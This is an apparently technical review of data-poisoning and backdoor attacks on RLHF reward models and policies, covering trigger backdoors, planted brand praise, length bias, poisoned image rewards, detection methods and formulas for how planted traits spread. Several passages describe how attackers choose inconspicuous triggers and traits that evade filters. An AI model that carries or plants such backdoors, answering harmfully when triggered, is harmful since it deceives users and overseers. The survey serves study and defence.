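The backdoor transferred fully from the reward model to the policy, whereas Rando and Tramèr's often failed to transfer. The easier task is a likely reason. GPT-2 only had to answer "positive" or "negative", so it would often have given the attacker's answer from the start of training, and the reward could reinforce it immediately. A model trained to be safe gives harmful replies to arbitrary requests much less often. The result is therefore weak evidence about chatbots. It is more relevant to anyone who downloads a reward model, because the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to raise suspicion.

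A trigger can also sit in the response. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes backdoored reward models that respond to a word such as "GOOD!" or to a whole sentence in one of the two responses, yet still judge clean pairs correctly. Because the trigger appears in only one response, it can raise that response's score directly, without changing how much weight the model gives to harmfulness. To find it, an auditor has to add the candidate string to one response at a time and measure how much the score rises, since adding it to the prompt may have no visible effect.

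### An angry tone as the trigger

The backdoor in *GREAT* is meant to open whenever a prompt combines a violent request with an angry remark, whatever the wording.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry phrases on subjects from sport to court cases, and kept 560 for testing. They grouped the rest by similarity and picked the most typical phrase in each group. They attached these phrases to violent prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and swapped the labels. At a poisoning rate of 1% they used 100 phrases, each about four times, and at 10% they used 2,000 phrases, each about twice.

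The main experiments used DPO. With 1% of the training data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, gave harmful answers to 72% of violent prompts with unseen angry phrases. With 10% poisoned, the figure was 86%. Phrases on subjects absent from the training phrases worked equally well. Anger could also trigger the backdoor in the middle of a conversation. When a model refused a violent request and the simulated user replied angrily, the model complied within three attempts 75% of the time.

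Two further experiments used PPO with a poisoned reward model. Llama-3.2-3B answered harmfully 66% of the time at 1% poisoning and 75% at 10%, again with unseen phrases. Google's Gemma-2B reached 57% and 69%. These rates are slightly lower than with DPO, but the experiments show that a reward model can pass on a backdoor whose trigger has no fixed wording.

The high rates need some caution. The researchers report that the Llama-3.2-3B policies gave harmful answers to 22% of "normal" inputs, but these inputs combine 50 violent requests without a trigger with 150 harmless prompts. If most of the harmful answers came from the violent requests, the policies were answering those requests harmfully even without an angry remark. A fairer measure compares these policies with ones poisoned with "SUDO" and tested on the same angry phrases. The "SUDO" policies gave harmful answers 44% of the time at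 1% and 49% at 10%, so training on angry phrases added 22 and 26 percentage points.

This doubt may also help explain a conflict with Rando and Tramèr, who saw no backdoor in the policy at a 1% poisoning rate. In *GREAT*, policies poisoned with "SUDO" at that rate under PPO gave harmful answers to about 62% of violent prompts containing the word. *GREAT* poisoned only violent prompts, similar to the single-topic attack that worked at a lower poisoning rate in Rando and Tramèr's study, and tuned its training settings on the "SUDO" attack. It also used GPT-4.1 to count harmful answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr compared average scores.

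### Tests on newer models

Most work on newer models has planted triggers with DPO. In the largest comparison, *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one of their attacks, the trigger was the ordinary sentence "What do you think?" and the planted behaviour was to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They poisoned 3% of the preference comparisons.

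With the trigger, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 mentioned the target 78 percentage points more often than a clean model did, averaged over the four targets. The increase was 31 points for the 7-billion version and less than one point for Yi-1.5-9B, a model of similar size. Without the trigger, most poisoned models mentioned the targets about as often as clean ones. Fu and colleagues did not find that larger models were generally more resistant, and some backdoors responded to triggers that the poisoned data did not contain.

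*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) used paraphrases as triggers and planted backdoors in Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B by poisoning 3% of the data. According to *SAFER* (2025), earlier work by Pathmanathan and others needed as little as 0.5% with DPO.

There is much less evidence on newer reward models. Apart from the PPO experiments in *GREAT*, which report results for the policies, tests of planted prompt triggers in reward models rely on LLaMA-2. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used Rando and Tramèr's 2023 model as its only backdoored example, and tested the newer Skywork models only for sensitivity to rewording and added phrases. Nobody in this line of work has shown whether 0.5% of false comparisons would reverse a current reward model as easily.

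A policy can have a backdoor even if its reward model is clean. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes how a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning that uses a program instead of a reward model to check answers.

### Signs of a trigger in the data and the model

The clearest sign of a hidden trigger is a string that reverses the reward model's preference in many unrelated pairs of responses, when other strings of the same length do not. Anyone with the reward model can run this test, but they need a candidate string first. Someone who also has the training comparisons can search them for candidates, though how well this works depends on the kind of trigger.

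An odd word is the easiest trigger to spot because it raises a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. Adding "SUDO" to a prompt raises its perplexity by 59%, while the angry phrases in *GREAT* raise it by only 2.7%. An attacker can also avoid a perplexity check by using a normal sentence. Pathmanathan and colleagues used "Now answer the question.", which passed but stood out in a simple count of repeated word sequences. A prompt rewritten in an informal style passed both checks, though such styles did not reliably produce a backdoor at low poisoning rates.

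The false labels of a fixed trigger are also easy to detect because the trigger repeats. Suppose a defender has an independent, clean scorer that agrees with honest labels 73% of the time, as Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned 7B model did. It should disagree with about 57 of 212 honest labels, but with about 155 of 212 swapped ones. The difference is about 15 standard deviations, which is too large to be explained by chance.

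The same scorer is of little use for a phrase that occurs only twice. It would disagree with both labels 53% of the time if someone had swapped them, and 7% of the time if they were honest, so in a large dataset it would also flag thousands of harmless phrases. The angry prompts as a group would stand out as clearly as "SUDO", but the defender would have to think of sorting prompts by anger. *GREAT* reports that GPT-5.2 was better at finding the poisoned comparisons when told that the triggers were angry, and better still when also told how the phrases looked in the prompts. Filtering the data with ONION, an automatic filter that looks for words that make a text improbable, and then retraining reduced the rate of harmful answers to unseen phrases only from 76% to 71%.

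A fixed trigger string can also leave traces in the trained model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which one entrant recovered the planted string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly by looking for words whose internal representations differed unusually between models. However, the organisers had poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong. A trigger such as an angry tone has no particular words whose representations would shift in this way.

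Once the model is in use, a trigger based on style, such as an angry tone, is harder to keep hidden than a random string. Nobody types "32.[4$][$.&?;$" by accident, but many users write angrily, and some of them will set off the backdoor without meaning to. Before release, a defender can look for this kind of trigger by rewriting test prompts in different tones and checking whether the reward model still ranks the responses in the same order. This test does not require the attacker's exact words, but it covers only the tones the defender thinks to try.

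## Recognising reward models that favour chosen content or length

A reward model that gives extra points for naming a brand on every prompt has no trigger for an auditor to find. Anyone who thinks to check that brand can measure the bonus by scoring two similar responses to the same prompt, one with the brand name and one without, but few people would run this test for a trait they don't suspect. Researchers have planted such preferences for praise and criticism of well-known names, for longer answers and for details in generated images.

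### Praise and criticism of six targets

Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They tried to plant praise and criticism of each target in each of two datasets, which makes 24 combinations. They added comparisons amounting to 1% of the original number to the Reddit collection, called SHP. The helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data has only about 44,000 comparisons, and they added 2,000, or 4.6%.

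PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote the planted replies by rewriting replies that people had preferred so that they mentioned the target favourably or unfavourably. In the largest group of added comparisons, the planted reply ranked above a reply that people had rejected. In another group, it ranked above a reply that mentioned the target in the opposite tone. In the rest, a rejected reply that didn't mention the target ranked above a reply that mentioned it in the opposite tone.

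The reward model learns which tone to favour from the comparisons with opposite-tone replies. When the researchers left these comparisons out, the reward models favoured any mention of the target. On HH-RLHF, 99% of the time, these models scored a reply with the wrong tone above the reply people had preferred. With all three kinds of comparison, the figure was 21%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues measured the strength of the planted preference by comparing the planted reply with the one people had preferred, because none of the added comparisons contained this pairing. On average, the poisoned reward models scored the planted reply higher in 80% to 95% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the tone. For individual targets, the range was 71% to 97%. Accuracy on clean data stayed at about 72% on HH-RLHF and 73% on SHP, the same as without poison.

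Poisoning changed the reward model's preferences much more on HH-RLHF than on SHP. The clean HH-RLHF model preferred the favourable planted replies in 31% of pairs and the critical ones in 14%, and poisoning raised these figures to 95% and 80%. The clean SHP model already preferred the planted replies 62% to 67% of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more polished text than Reddit users do. The poisoned SHP models' 91% preference for favourable replies therefore includes a good deal of ordinary preference for better writing. An auditor without a clean model for comparison needs pairs that differ only in the trait.

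Length may also explain part of the effect on HH-RLHF, because its replies are short and PaLM 2 usually had to lengthen them to fit the target in. Always picking the longer reply would have chosen the planted one 77% of the time on HH-RLHF and 57% on SHP. The poisoned reward models exceeded both figures by a wide margin, so length can't account for the whole effect.

To check whether the models had learned the specific name, the researchers replaced each target with something similar, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell. The average preference for the planted reply fell from 88% to 64% on HH-RLHF and from 90% to 75% on SHP. They conclude that the reward models respond to the particular name. However, 64% is far above the 22% that the clean HH-RLHF model gave to the original planted replies, so a large part of the bonus seems to have spread to similar names or to promotional wording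 in general. The spread was greatest when migrants replaced refugees, with favourable replies about migrants beating the preferred reply 91% of the time. An auditor who tests Pepsi may therefore notice a bonus planted for Coca Cola.

With about half as many added comparisons, the poisoned models still preferred the planted reply in 86% of HH-RLHF pairs and 79% of SHP pairs. On HH-RLHF they also lost most of their sensitivity to tone. A smaller reward model learned to favour praise almost as strongly as the larger one, but on HH-RLHF it preferred critical replies only 54% of the time.

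### Three rounds of best-of-N

The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies, again including planted ones, which amounted to 2.3% of the original fine-tuning data for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP. The policy had therefore seen examples of the target trait before the reward model scored any of its responses.

After each round, the researchers measured the share of test prompts whose top-ranked response named the target in the intended tone. They called an attack successful if this share rose over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. By this measure, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. The table shows seven of the combinations, and its second column gives the reward model's preference for the planted reply over the preferred one.

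| Dataset, target and tone | Reward model's preference | Before best-of-N | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Coca Cola, praise | 97.0% | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| HH-RLHF, refugees, praise | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Coca Cola, criticism | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Pfizer, criticism | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
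| SHP, Shell, praise | 88.0% | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| SHP, Shell, criticism | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| SHP, Coca Cola, praise | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

The language model learned to praise the target in 11 of 12 combinations of target and dataset. On HH-RLHF, it praised each of the six targets on more than 99% of prompts after three rounds, and on SHP it praised four of the six on 93% or more. It learned to criticise the target in only 7 of 12 combinations, and never did so on more than about 75% of prompts.

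One reason is that the policy rarely wrote criticism at the start. On HH-RLHF, praise of the targets initially appeared for 3% to 14% of prompts and criticism for 0.3% to 2.4%, although the researchers had added the same number of planted replies for each. The HH-RLHF reward models had also learned the preference for criticism less well. The results for Shell on SHP partly separate these two explanations. There, the reward model favoured criticism slightly more strongly than the corresponding model favoured praise, yet criticism faded while praise spread to nearly every prompt. The large difference in starting frequency is therefore the more likely cause.

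### Two thresholds and a clean second opinion

From the 24 results, Baumgärtner and colleagues found a threshold for each model. For the reward model, it was a preference of 82.8% for the planted reply. Only one attack succeeded below that level, the criticism of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF. Three of the 20 attacks at or above it still failed, including praise of Coca Cola on SHP, where the reward model preferred the planted reply 94% of the time.

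Every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model already named the target in the intended tone more than 5.3% of the time before best-of-N. Six attacks also succeeded from below this threshold. For example, praise of refugees on HH-RLHF rose from 3.1% to 99.7%. A developer who finds a trait in 2% of responses therefore can't assume it will stay rare. The threshold should also depend on how many responses the developer samples, because best-of-N can select only from what the fine-tuned model writes.

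The researchers infer that someone who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that an unpoisoned policy mentions more than 5.3% of the time, but they did not test this. All 24 attacks also poisoned the fine-tuning data, and all used the same pair of model sizes from one family, so the two numbers apply to these runs and are a poor basis for a safety limit.

The researchers approximated the opposite case, in which the attacker reaches only the policy's fine-tuning data. They had a clean reward model pick the best of the responses that the poisoned policies had written. After fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean model seldom picked responses that named the target, although the policy had written some and the poisoned reward model favoured them. It picked them often only once most of the available responses named the target. The researchers did not train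 the policy on the clean model's choices, so the test covers only one step of selection. Based on this result, they suggest that developers take the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

### Longer answers from flipped labels

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted a preference for longer answers without writing new text. They chose length because commercial services charge by the token (a word fragment), so longer answers cost users more. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and trained a reward model and a policy from LLaMA-7B with PPO.

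The RankPoison method chooses which preference labels to flip. It considers only comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response. It then discards those in which a clean reward model gives the two responses very different quality scores, since flipping them would make the trained reward model less accurate about safety. It measures this damage by the change in training loss, which equals the gap between the two scores. It then flips the remaining comparisons with the greatest difference in length.

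The policy trained with the resulting reward model gave answers averaging 86 tokens, up from 63 without the attack. Its answer was longer than the clean policy's on 73% of prompts. When the researchers instead picked at random among the comparisons where the shorter response had won, the average was 74 tokens, and answers were longer on 57% of prompts. The random choice also did more damage to safety, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while RankPoison raised it to 9.9%.

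Tests of the reward model showed little of this. Its accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones fell by only one percentage point, from 70% to 69%. The clean reward model scored the longer response higher in only 42% of test pairs, probably because refusals in safety data tend to be shorter than harmful instructions. The attack removed this preference for short answers, raising the figure to 50%, so an auditor who treated 50% as unbiased would have passed the model.

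Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model's preference for length does not reliably predict how long the policy's answers will be. Of the three reward-model training lengths they tried, a single pass through the data produced the strongest preference for length but the shortest policy answers. Longer PPO training made answers longer and less often harmful, so a check on the policy after brief training could underestimate the final effect.

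Poisoning 1% of the labels did not make answers longer, and the attack needed at least 3%. Wu and colleagues used only 0.3% to push a single target response to the top on safety data. Length probably takes more poison because the two responses differ in length in almost every honest comparison, so honest labels contradict the false ones far more often than they would for an obscure brand. The attack also became less effective above 5%, because it ran out of suitable comparisons with a large difference in length.

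The attack also worked on other models and data. LLaMA-13B gave longer answers on 74% of prompts. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the average answer grew from 42 to 55 tokens, and the share of harmful answers hardly changed. Removing the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss only partly weakened the attack. Answers were still longer on 65% of prompts, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12%. All of these experiments assume an attacker who can see the entire dataset, which an ordinary annotator cannot.

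Reward models often learn to prefer longer answers from unpoisoned data too, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length in human preferences. Forcing a reward model to ignore length can make it misjudge answers to questions that need long ones. In one study the paper cites, two methods of reducing the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

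A fairer test of length bias is whether verbosity alone makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one, rather than whether the model prefers long answers in general. *One Bias After Another* (2026) runs this test on school mathematics questions, whose answers can be short or long and still correct. The test measures harm from a length preference whatever its origin, and it would not wrongly flag a reward model that values useful detail.

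### Image attributes behind correct-looking labels

In the attacks on brands and length, some labels conflict with what an honest annotator would choose. BadReward, an attack on image generators described in *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), avoids this weakness. The attacker submits pairs of images for annotation, and honest people choose the better image in each pair.

One image in each pair is a good picture that fits the prompt, and the other is visibly worse. The attacker has changed the pixel values in the good picture by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people don't notice. But the reward model relies on a frozen image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features, and the change makes those features resemble the features of a picture with an attribute the attacker wants. For example, a picture of an old person without glasses can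 have features like those of a picture with glasses. When people choose the better picture, they unknowingly teach the reward model to favour glasses.

The planted preferences apply to prompts that contain an everyday word or phrase, such as "old" or "CEO". These are technically triggers, but users can set them off without knowing a secret. For example, a user who asks for a picture of an old person would tend to get one with glasses. Duan and colleagues added about 2% poisoned pairs to 44,900 human comparisons and tested six attributes. The table gives the results for a reward model built on the encoder CLIP, and for two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained using GRPO with poisoned rewards. Each cell shows the clean figure, then the poisoned one.

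| Prompt and planted attribute | Reward model prefers the attribute | SDXL images with the attribute | Stable Diffusion 3.5 images with the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 26% → 98% | 3% → 61% | 5% → 93% |
| Attractive lady, black skin | 44% → 97% | 2% → 52% | 2% → 68% |
| CEO, baldness | 49% → 95% | 5% → 63% | 9% → 65% |
| Fruit, strawberries | 56% → 100% | 9% → 86% | 6% → 90% |
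| Cat, anime style | 45% → 91% | 4% → 53% | 0% → 2% |
| Old, eyeglasses | 51% → 90% | 27% → 84% | 8% → 88% |

A second type of reward model, ImageReward, gave similar results, with poisoned preferences between 88% and 98%. The poisoning also worked when the generators were trained directly on the comparisons with DPO, and 97% of SDXL's pictures of old people then included glasses.

The one clear failure was the anime cat on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The clean generator had produced none in 256 images, so there was probably nothing for the reward to reinforce. Even DPO, which learns from supplied images rather than the generator's own samples, reached only 16%. But the 5.3% threshold from best-of-N on text doesn't carry over to this setting, because GRPO succeeded with several attributes that started well below it, including one that rose from 1.6% to 68%. GRPO scales advantages within groups,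 here of four images, which can strongly reinforce a rare image with a slightly higher reward.

Human review of the labels rarely catches this attack. In a blind study with 120 poisoned pairs and three annotators per pair, people chose the altered image in 92% of pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as odd. The best of six statistical filters caught 24% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, and part of that detection may have come from differences between the image generators used for the two sets. The attacker must know which encoder the reward model uses, but many reward models use one of a few public encoders.

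A reward model can also learn an unwanted preference from honest labels without altered images. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that a reward model can learn to favour a keyword if better responses tend to contain it, even when annotators judge only quality.

### How natural the trait looks

A second round of annotation would catch fewer of the false comparisons than one might expect, even for the brand attack. The clean SHP reward model ranked the planted reply above the rejected one in 80% of the added comparisons, while it matched only 73% of the honest labels, so searching for labels that contradict a clean scorer would miss most of the false ones. On HH-RLHF the figure for added comparisons was 58%, low enough to stand out if someone grouped the comparisons by company name. RankPoison's flipped labels contradict human choices, but mostly in cases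 where the clean scorer rated the two responses similarly.

A careful reader is more likely to detect the poisoning by reading the planted replies themselves. They scored as very similar to the originals on automatic measures, but some are absurd. One reply to a request for a major battle of the American Civil War gives Pfizer's vaccine effort as a good example. Another ends its advice about wrinkles by praising Coca Cola for quenching thirst.

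The trained policies differ even more in how visible the trait is. Few users would find an extra 23 tokens in an answer about safety strange. GPT-4 rated the longer answers from Wang and colleagues' policy as more helpful than the clean policy's on 18% of questions and less helpful on 12%. A single picture of an old person with glasses is also unremarkable, and the change shows only in a count over many pictures. Filters for unsafe images do little against such traits. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the better of two filters cut the share of accident pictures that contained blood and got through from 62% to 4%, but neither filter reduced any of the other five attributes by more than 3 percentage points. Standard benchmarks also miss the planted trait because they contain no questions about it.

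An unusual word is much easier to notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case in its own products. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality scored outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task in 76% of the datasets the company checked. After GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT wrote "goblin" nearly three times as often as before, which did not seem alarming at the time. The habit became strong enough in later models that users and employees kept reporting it.

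OpenAI then found the cause by looking at where the mentions occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 67% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit had also spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because later training reused model outputs that contained the word. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the source. If the reward had favoured a more common word, or slightly longer answers, the investigation might have started much later.

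### Why a strong effect gives itself away

A reward model that gives a bonus for a trait on all prompts also rewards the trait where it makes no sense. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe some of their own attacks as over-aggressive because the final policy mentioned the target in almost every response, even when the prompt was unrelated. A user would notice this within a few conversations.

The attacker has little control over how often the trained model produces the chosen content. On HH-RLHF, praise of refugees appeared on 20% of prompts after one round, 79% after two and nearly all after three, and the developer decides how many rounds to run. A weaker bonus might have no effect. Some attacks did settle at a moderate level, though nobody had designed them to. For example, criticism of Pfizer on SHP stayed at 18% to 19% in all three rounds. Even at that level, unprompted criticism of one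 company in almost a fifth of responses would be conspicuous.

With RankPoison, an attacker has to accept a smaller increase in answer length to stay hidden. Without the step that protects the safety judgement, answers grew to 116 tokens, but 17% were harmful, more than twice the clean rate, and a routine safety test would probably have flagged the problem. With that step, answers lengthened by less than half as much. The same method could also produce a far more obvious change. When Wang and colleagues flipped labels to favour exclamation marks, these appeared in 76% of responses, compared with 2% without the attack.

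An attacker who can't control how strongly the trained model will favour a trait would do best to pick one that looks acceptable even when it appears in nearly every output. Strawberries would look acceptable in pictures of fruit, unlike a soft drink in advice about wrinkles, so an auditor should give ordinary-looking traits at least as much attention as strange ones.

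## Calculating how much of the distortion reaches the policy

In Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments, praise of refugees spread to nearly every prompt on HH-RLHF, while praise of Coca Cola reached only 6% on SHP. Both began at about 3%, and the reward models preferred the planted replies about equally often. Forecasting the spread therefore requires knowing how many points the trait adds to a reply's score, how often the policy already shows the trait, and how hard and how long training pushes toward high scores, as well as the share of comparisons that planted replies win.

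### The end point under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training has a definite end point. The policy gains by making a high-scoring response more likely until the growing penalty cancels the extra reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this point with a Lagrange multiplier, which enforces the rule that the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, the score minus the penalty is the same for every response to a given prompt. Solving for π gives

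π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call this formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists derived it in 2005 and 2007, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

To forecast a planted trait, write p for the share of the reference model's responses that have it and δ for the uplift. Suppose that δ is the same for every response with the trait, and that these responses are otherwise as good as the rest. Adding up the probabilities of the two groups, everything except the uplift cancels, and the new share p* satisfies

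p*/(1 − p*) = p/(1 − p) · exp(δ/β).

The odds of the trait grow by a factor of exp(δ/β), where δ is the uplift. If the trait starts at 1% and the uplift is one point, a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and raises the share to about 7%. A β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the share above 99%. The table gives the final share for an uplift of one point.

| Starting share | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
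|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |

Only the ratio δ/β matters, so an uplift of half a point at β = 0.1 has the same effect as one point at β = 0.2. If the developer rescales the rewards before training, as many do, δ must be measured on the new scale. The trait reaches half of all responses when β = δ/log((1 − p)/p), which is δ/4.6 for a trait that starts in 1% of responses. A developer who knows the uplift can use this formula to see how close a planned β is to the part of the table where the trait's share changes quickly.

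The formula also joins up with the earlier one for the uplift, log(n₊/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ count the comparisons that a brand wins and loses. The odds of the brand in the policy then grow by a factor of

(n₊/n₋)^(1/β).

In the earlier example, 200 false comparisons gave the brand 400 wins and 200 defeats, a ratio of two. At β = 0.5, the odds quadruple, which raises a trait's share from 1% to about 4%. At β = 0.1, the odds grow 1,024-fold, and the share reaches 91%. The effect of the same 200 false labels therefore depends heavily on β, which the attacker doesn't control.

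The assumption of a constant uplift needs checking. Suppose the uplift is two points on half of the prompts and zero on the other half, which still averages one. At β = 0.5, a 1% trait rises to about 36% on the first half and stays at 1% on the second, for an overall share of 18%. Putting the average uplift into the formula would give only 7%. An auditor should therefore measure the uplift on each prompt, forecast the trait's share for each, and then average the forecasts.

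The other assumption, that responses with the trait are otherwise as good as the rest, often fails too. If they score c points lower for other reasons, δ − c replaces δ. In the earlier calculation, an attacker falsified comparisons in which the branded reply was two points worse apart from the brand, and the reward model learned to add about 1.5 points for the brand. In training, that reward model would favour replies that mention the brand without otherwise getting worse. A clumsy reply like the attacker's would still score half a point lower than an unbranded one, and at β = 0.1 a 1% share of such replies would shrink to less than 0.01%.

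With no penalty, the formula's limit is 100% for any positive uplift. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the aim of maximising average reward. The KL penalty only opposes the pressure, so a developer has to tune it. Real networks may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. In that case, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training at small β may settle on a handful of high-scoring responses, because any advantage in reward comes to outweigh closeness to the reference model. Such a policy might praise the brand in the same few sentences every time.

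### What best-of-N selects

For best-of-N, the simplest forecast assumes that a response with the trait always beats one without it. The selected response then lacks the trait only if all N samples lack it, so the trait's share becomes

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 32 samples, a starting share of 1% becomes 27.5%. All of Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacks succeeded when the starting share was above 5.3%, and a share of 5.3% becomes 82.5%. In the 1% case, if the policy then learns to imitate the selected responses perfectly, a second round starts at 27.5% and ends at nearly 100%. If a developer uses best-of-N only to pick the answer to show, the share stays at 27.5%.

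These figures are upper limits for one round. With no uplift, selection leaves the share at p. Between these extremes, the share depends on the size of the uplift relative to the ordinary spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, so an uplift that looks large in points may have little effect if the policy's responses vary widely in quality. If those scores follow a normal distribution, an uplift of one standard deviation raises a trait's share from 1% to about 5%, and an uplift of two raises it to about 14%.

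This may help explain why praise of Coca Cola stalled on SHP. Part of the reward model's preference there was probably for PaLM 2's better writing, and the bonus for the brand itself may have been small. The policy's own replies praising the brand would not have been as well written.

### GRPO and small uplifts

The earlier GRPO example, in which a small uplift had as much effect as a large one, can be put in general terms. Take a group of eight responses that tie on everything except that one of them has the trait. The mean is δ/8, so the response with the trait is 7δ/8 above it and the others are δ/8 below. The standard deviation is √7·δ/8. Dividing, δ cancels:

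advantage = (7δ/8) / (√7·δ/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The other seven responses each get an advantage of −0.38. The size of the uplift affects these advantages only because implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Without dividing by the standard deviation, an uplift of 0.1 would give the response an advantage of only 0.0875, about one-thirtieth as large.

More generally, if k of G otherwise tied responses have the trait, each of those k gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). This advantage is largest when few responses in the group have the trait, falls to 1 when half do, and is zero when all do, because all the scores are then equal.

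Exact ties are rare with a reward model's finely graded scores, so 2.65 is an extreme case. If the scores in a group would have a spread of one point without the uplift, an uplift of 0.1 adds only about 0.1 to the advantage. Groups come closer to a tie when a program marks answers right or wrong and a reward model adds a little for style. If all eight answers are right, differences in style decide all the advantages, so even a bonus much smaller than the reward for correctness matters. A forecast for GRPO should therefore use δ divided by the typical spread within a group. Putting the raw uplift into the KL formula can badly underestimate the effect.

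### What keeps a trait from spreading

The KL formula describes where training would end if it could try every response and run for as long as necessary. For a trait that appears in one response in a million, an uplift of one point and a β of 0.05 give a final share of 99.8%. A small run of 100 updates, with 16 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt, produces only 12,800 responses. The chance that any of them has the trait is a little over 1%, so the reward model would almost certainly never score a response with the trait, and training would not reinforce it.

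A policy that has not sampled a trait is only partly protected from learning it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of its responses, so rewarding one kind can make similar kinds more likely. For example, reinforcing polite recommendations of familiar drinks might raise the probability that the policy recommends an obscure one. Once the policy recommends that drink, the planted bonus applies directly.

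Backdoors are also limited by how few training prompts contain the trigger. Suppose that the trigger appears in 0.5% of the prompts in the same small run, which is eight prompts and 64 responses, and that the policy answers a harmful request 1% of the time. The policy then has a 53% chance of never giving a harmful answer after the trigger. Developers can remove most of an attacker's chances by keeping untrusted prompts out of the reinforcement learning phase.

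The length of the run matters more for rare traits than for common ones. Consider the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number that sets the probability of the trait, trained by plain policy gradient without a penalty. The average push on that number is proportional to δ·p(1 − p), and a given change in the number moves the share in proportion to p(1 − p) again. The share therefore grows at a rate proportional to

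δ·p²(1 − p)².

A trait spreads about 80 times as fast when it appears in 10% of responses as when it appears in 1%. In units of time set by the learning rate and the uplift, a trait that starts at 1% takes 108 units to reach half of all responses, and one that starts at 0.1% takes 1,013. If training stops after 300 units, the first trait has reached 99.5% while the second is still below 0.2%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls dynamics of this kind "rich-get-richer". Because of them, a check halfway through a run can find almost nothing wrong with a policy that is about to change quickly.

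When the planted trait makes a response worse, rewards for quality offset some or all of the trait's bonus, but the balance can shift during training. Branded replies that began as clumsy advertising may improve until the bonus exceeds the reward lost to lower quality. *Physics of RL*, another toy model, describes a related possibility, that some of an AI system's motivations may gain ground because they get better at obtaining reward faster than others do, even if they start out ineffective. A forecast based on the scores of the policy's first responses would miss such changes.

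### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements of what happens when a policy is optimised too far against an imperfect reward. Asking people at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold one.

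The small models' scores kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score fitted

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, and acted much like stopping early.

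A planted trait need not follow these curves, which describe a loss of real quality. Including a brand name in an otherwise good answer may not lower the gold model's score. A developer who stops training when that score peaks could therefore already have a policy that includes the brand name in almost every answer.

The KL divergence itself is an unreliable alarm as well. The smallest divergence that can take a trait from share p to share q is

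q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

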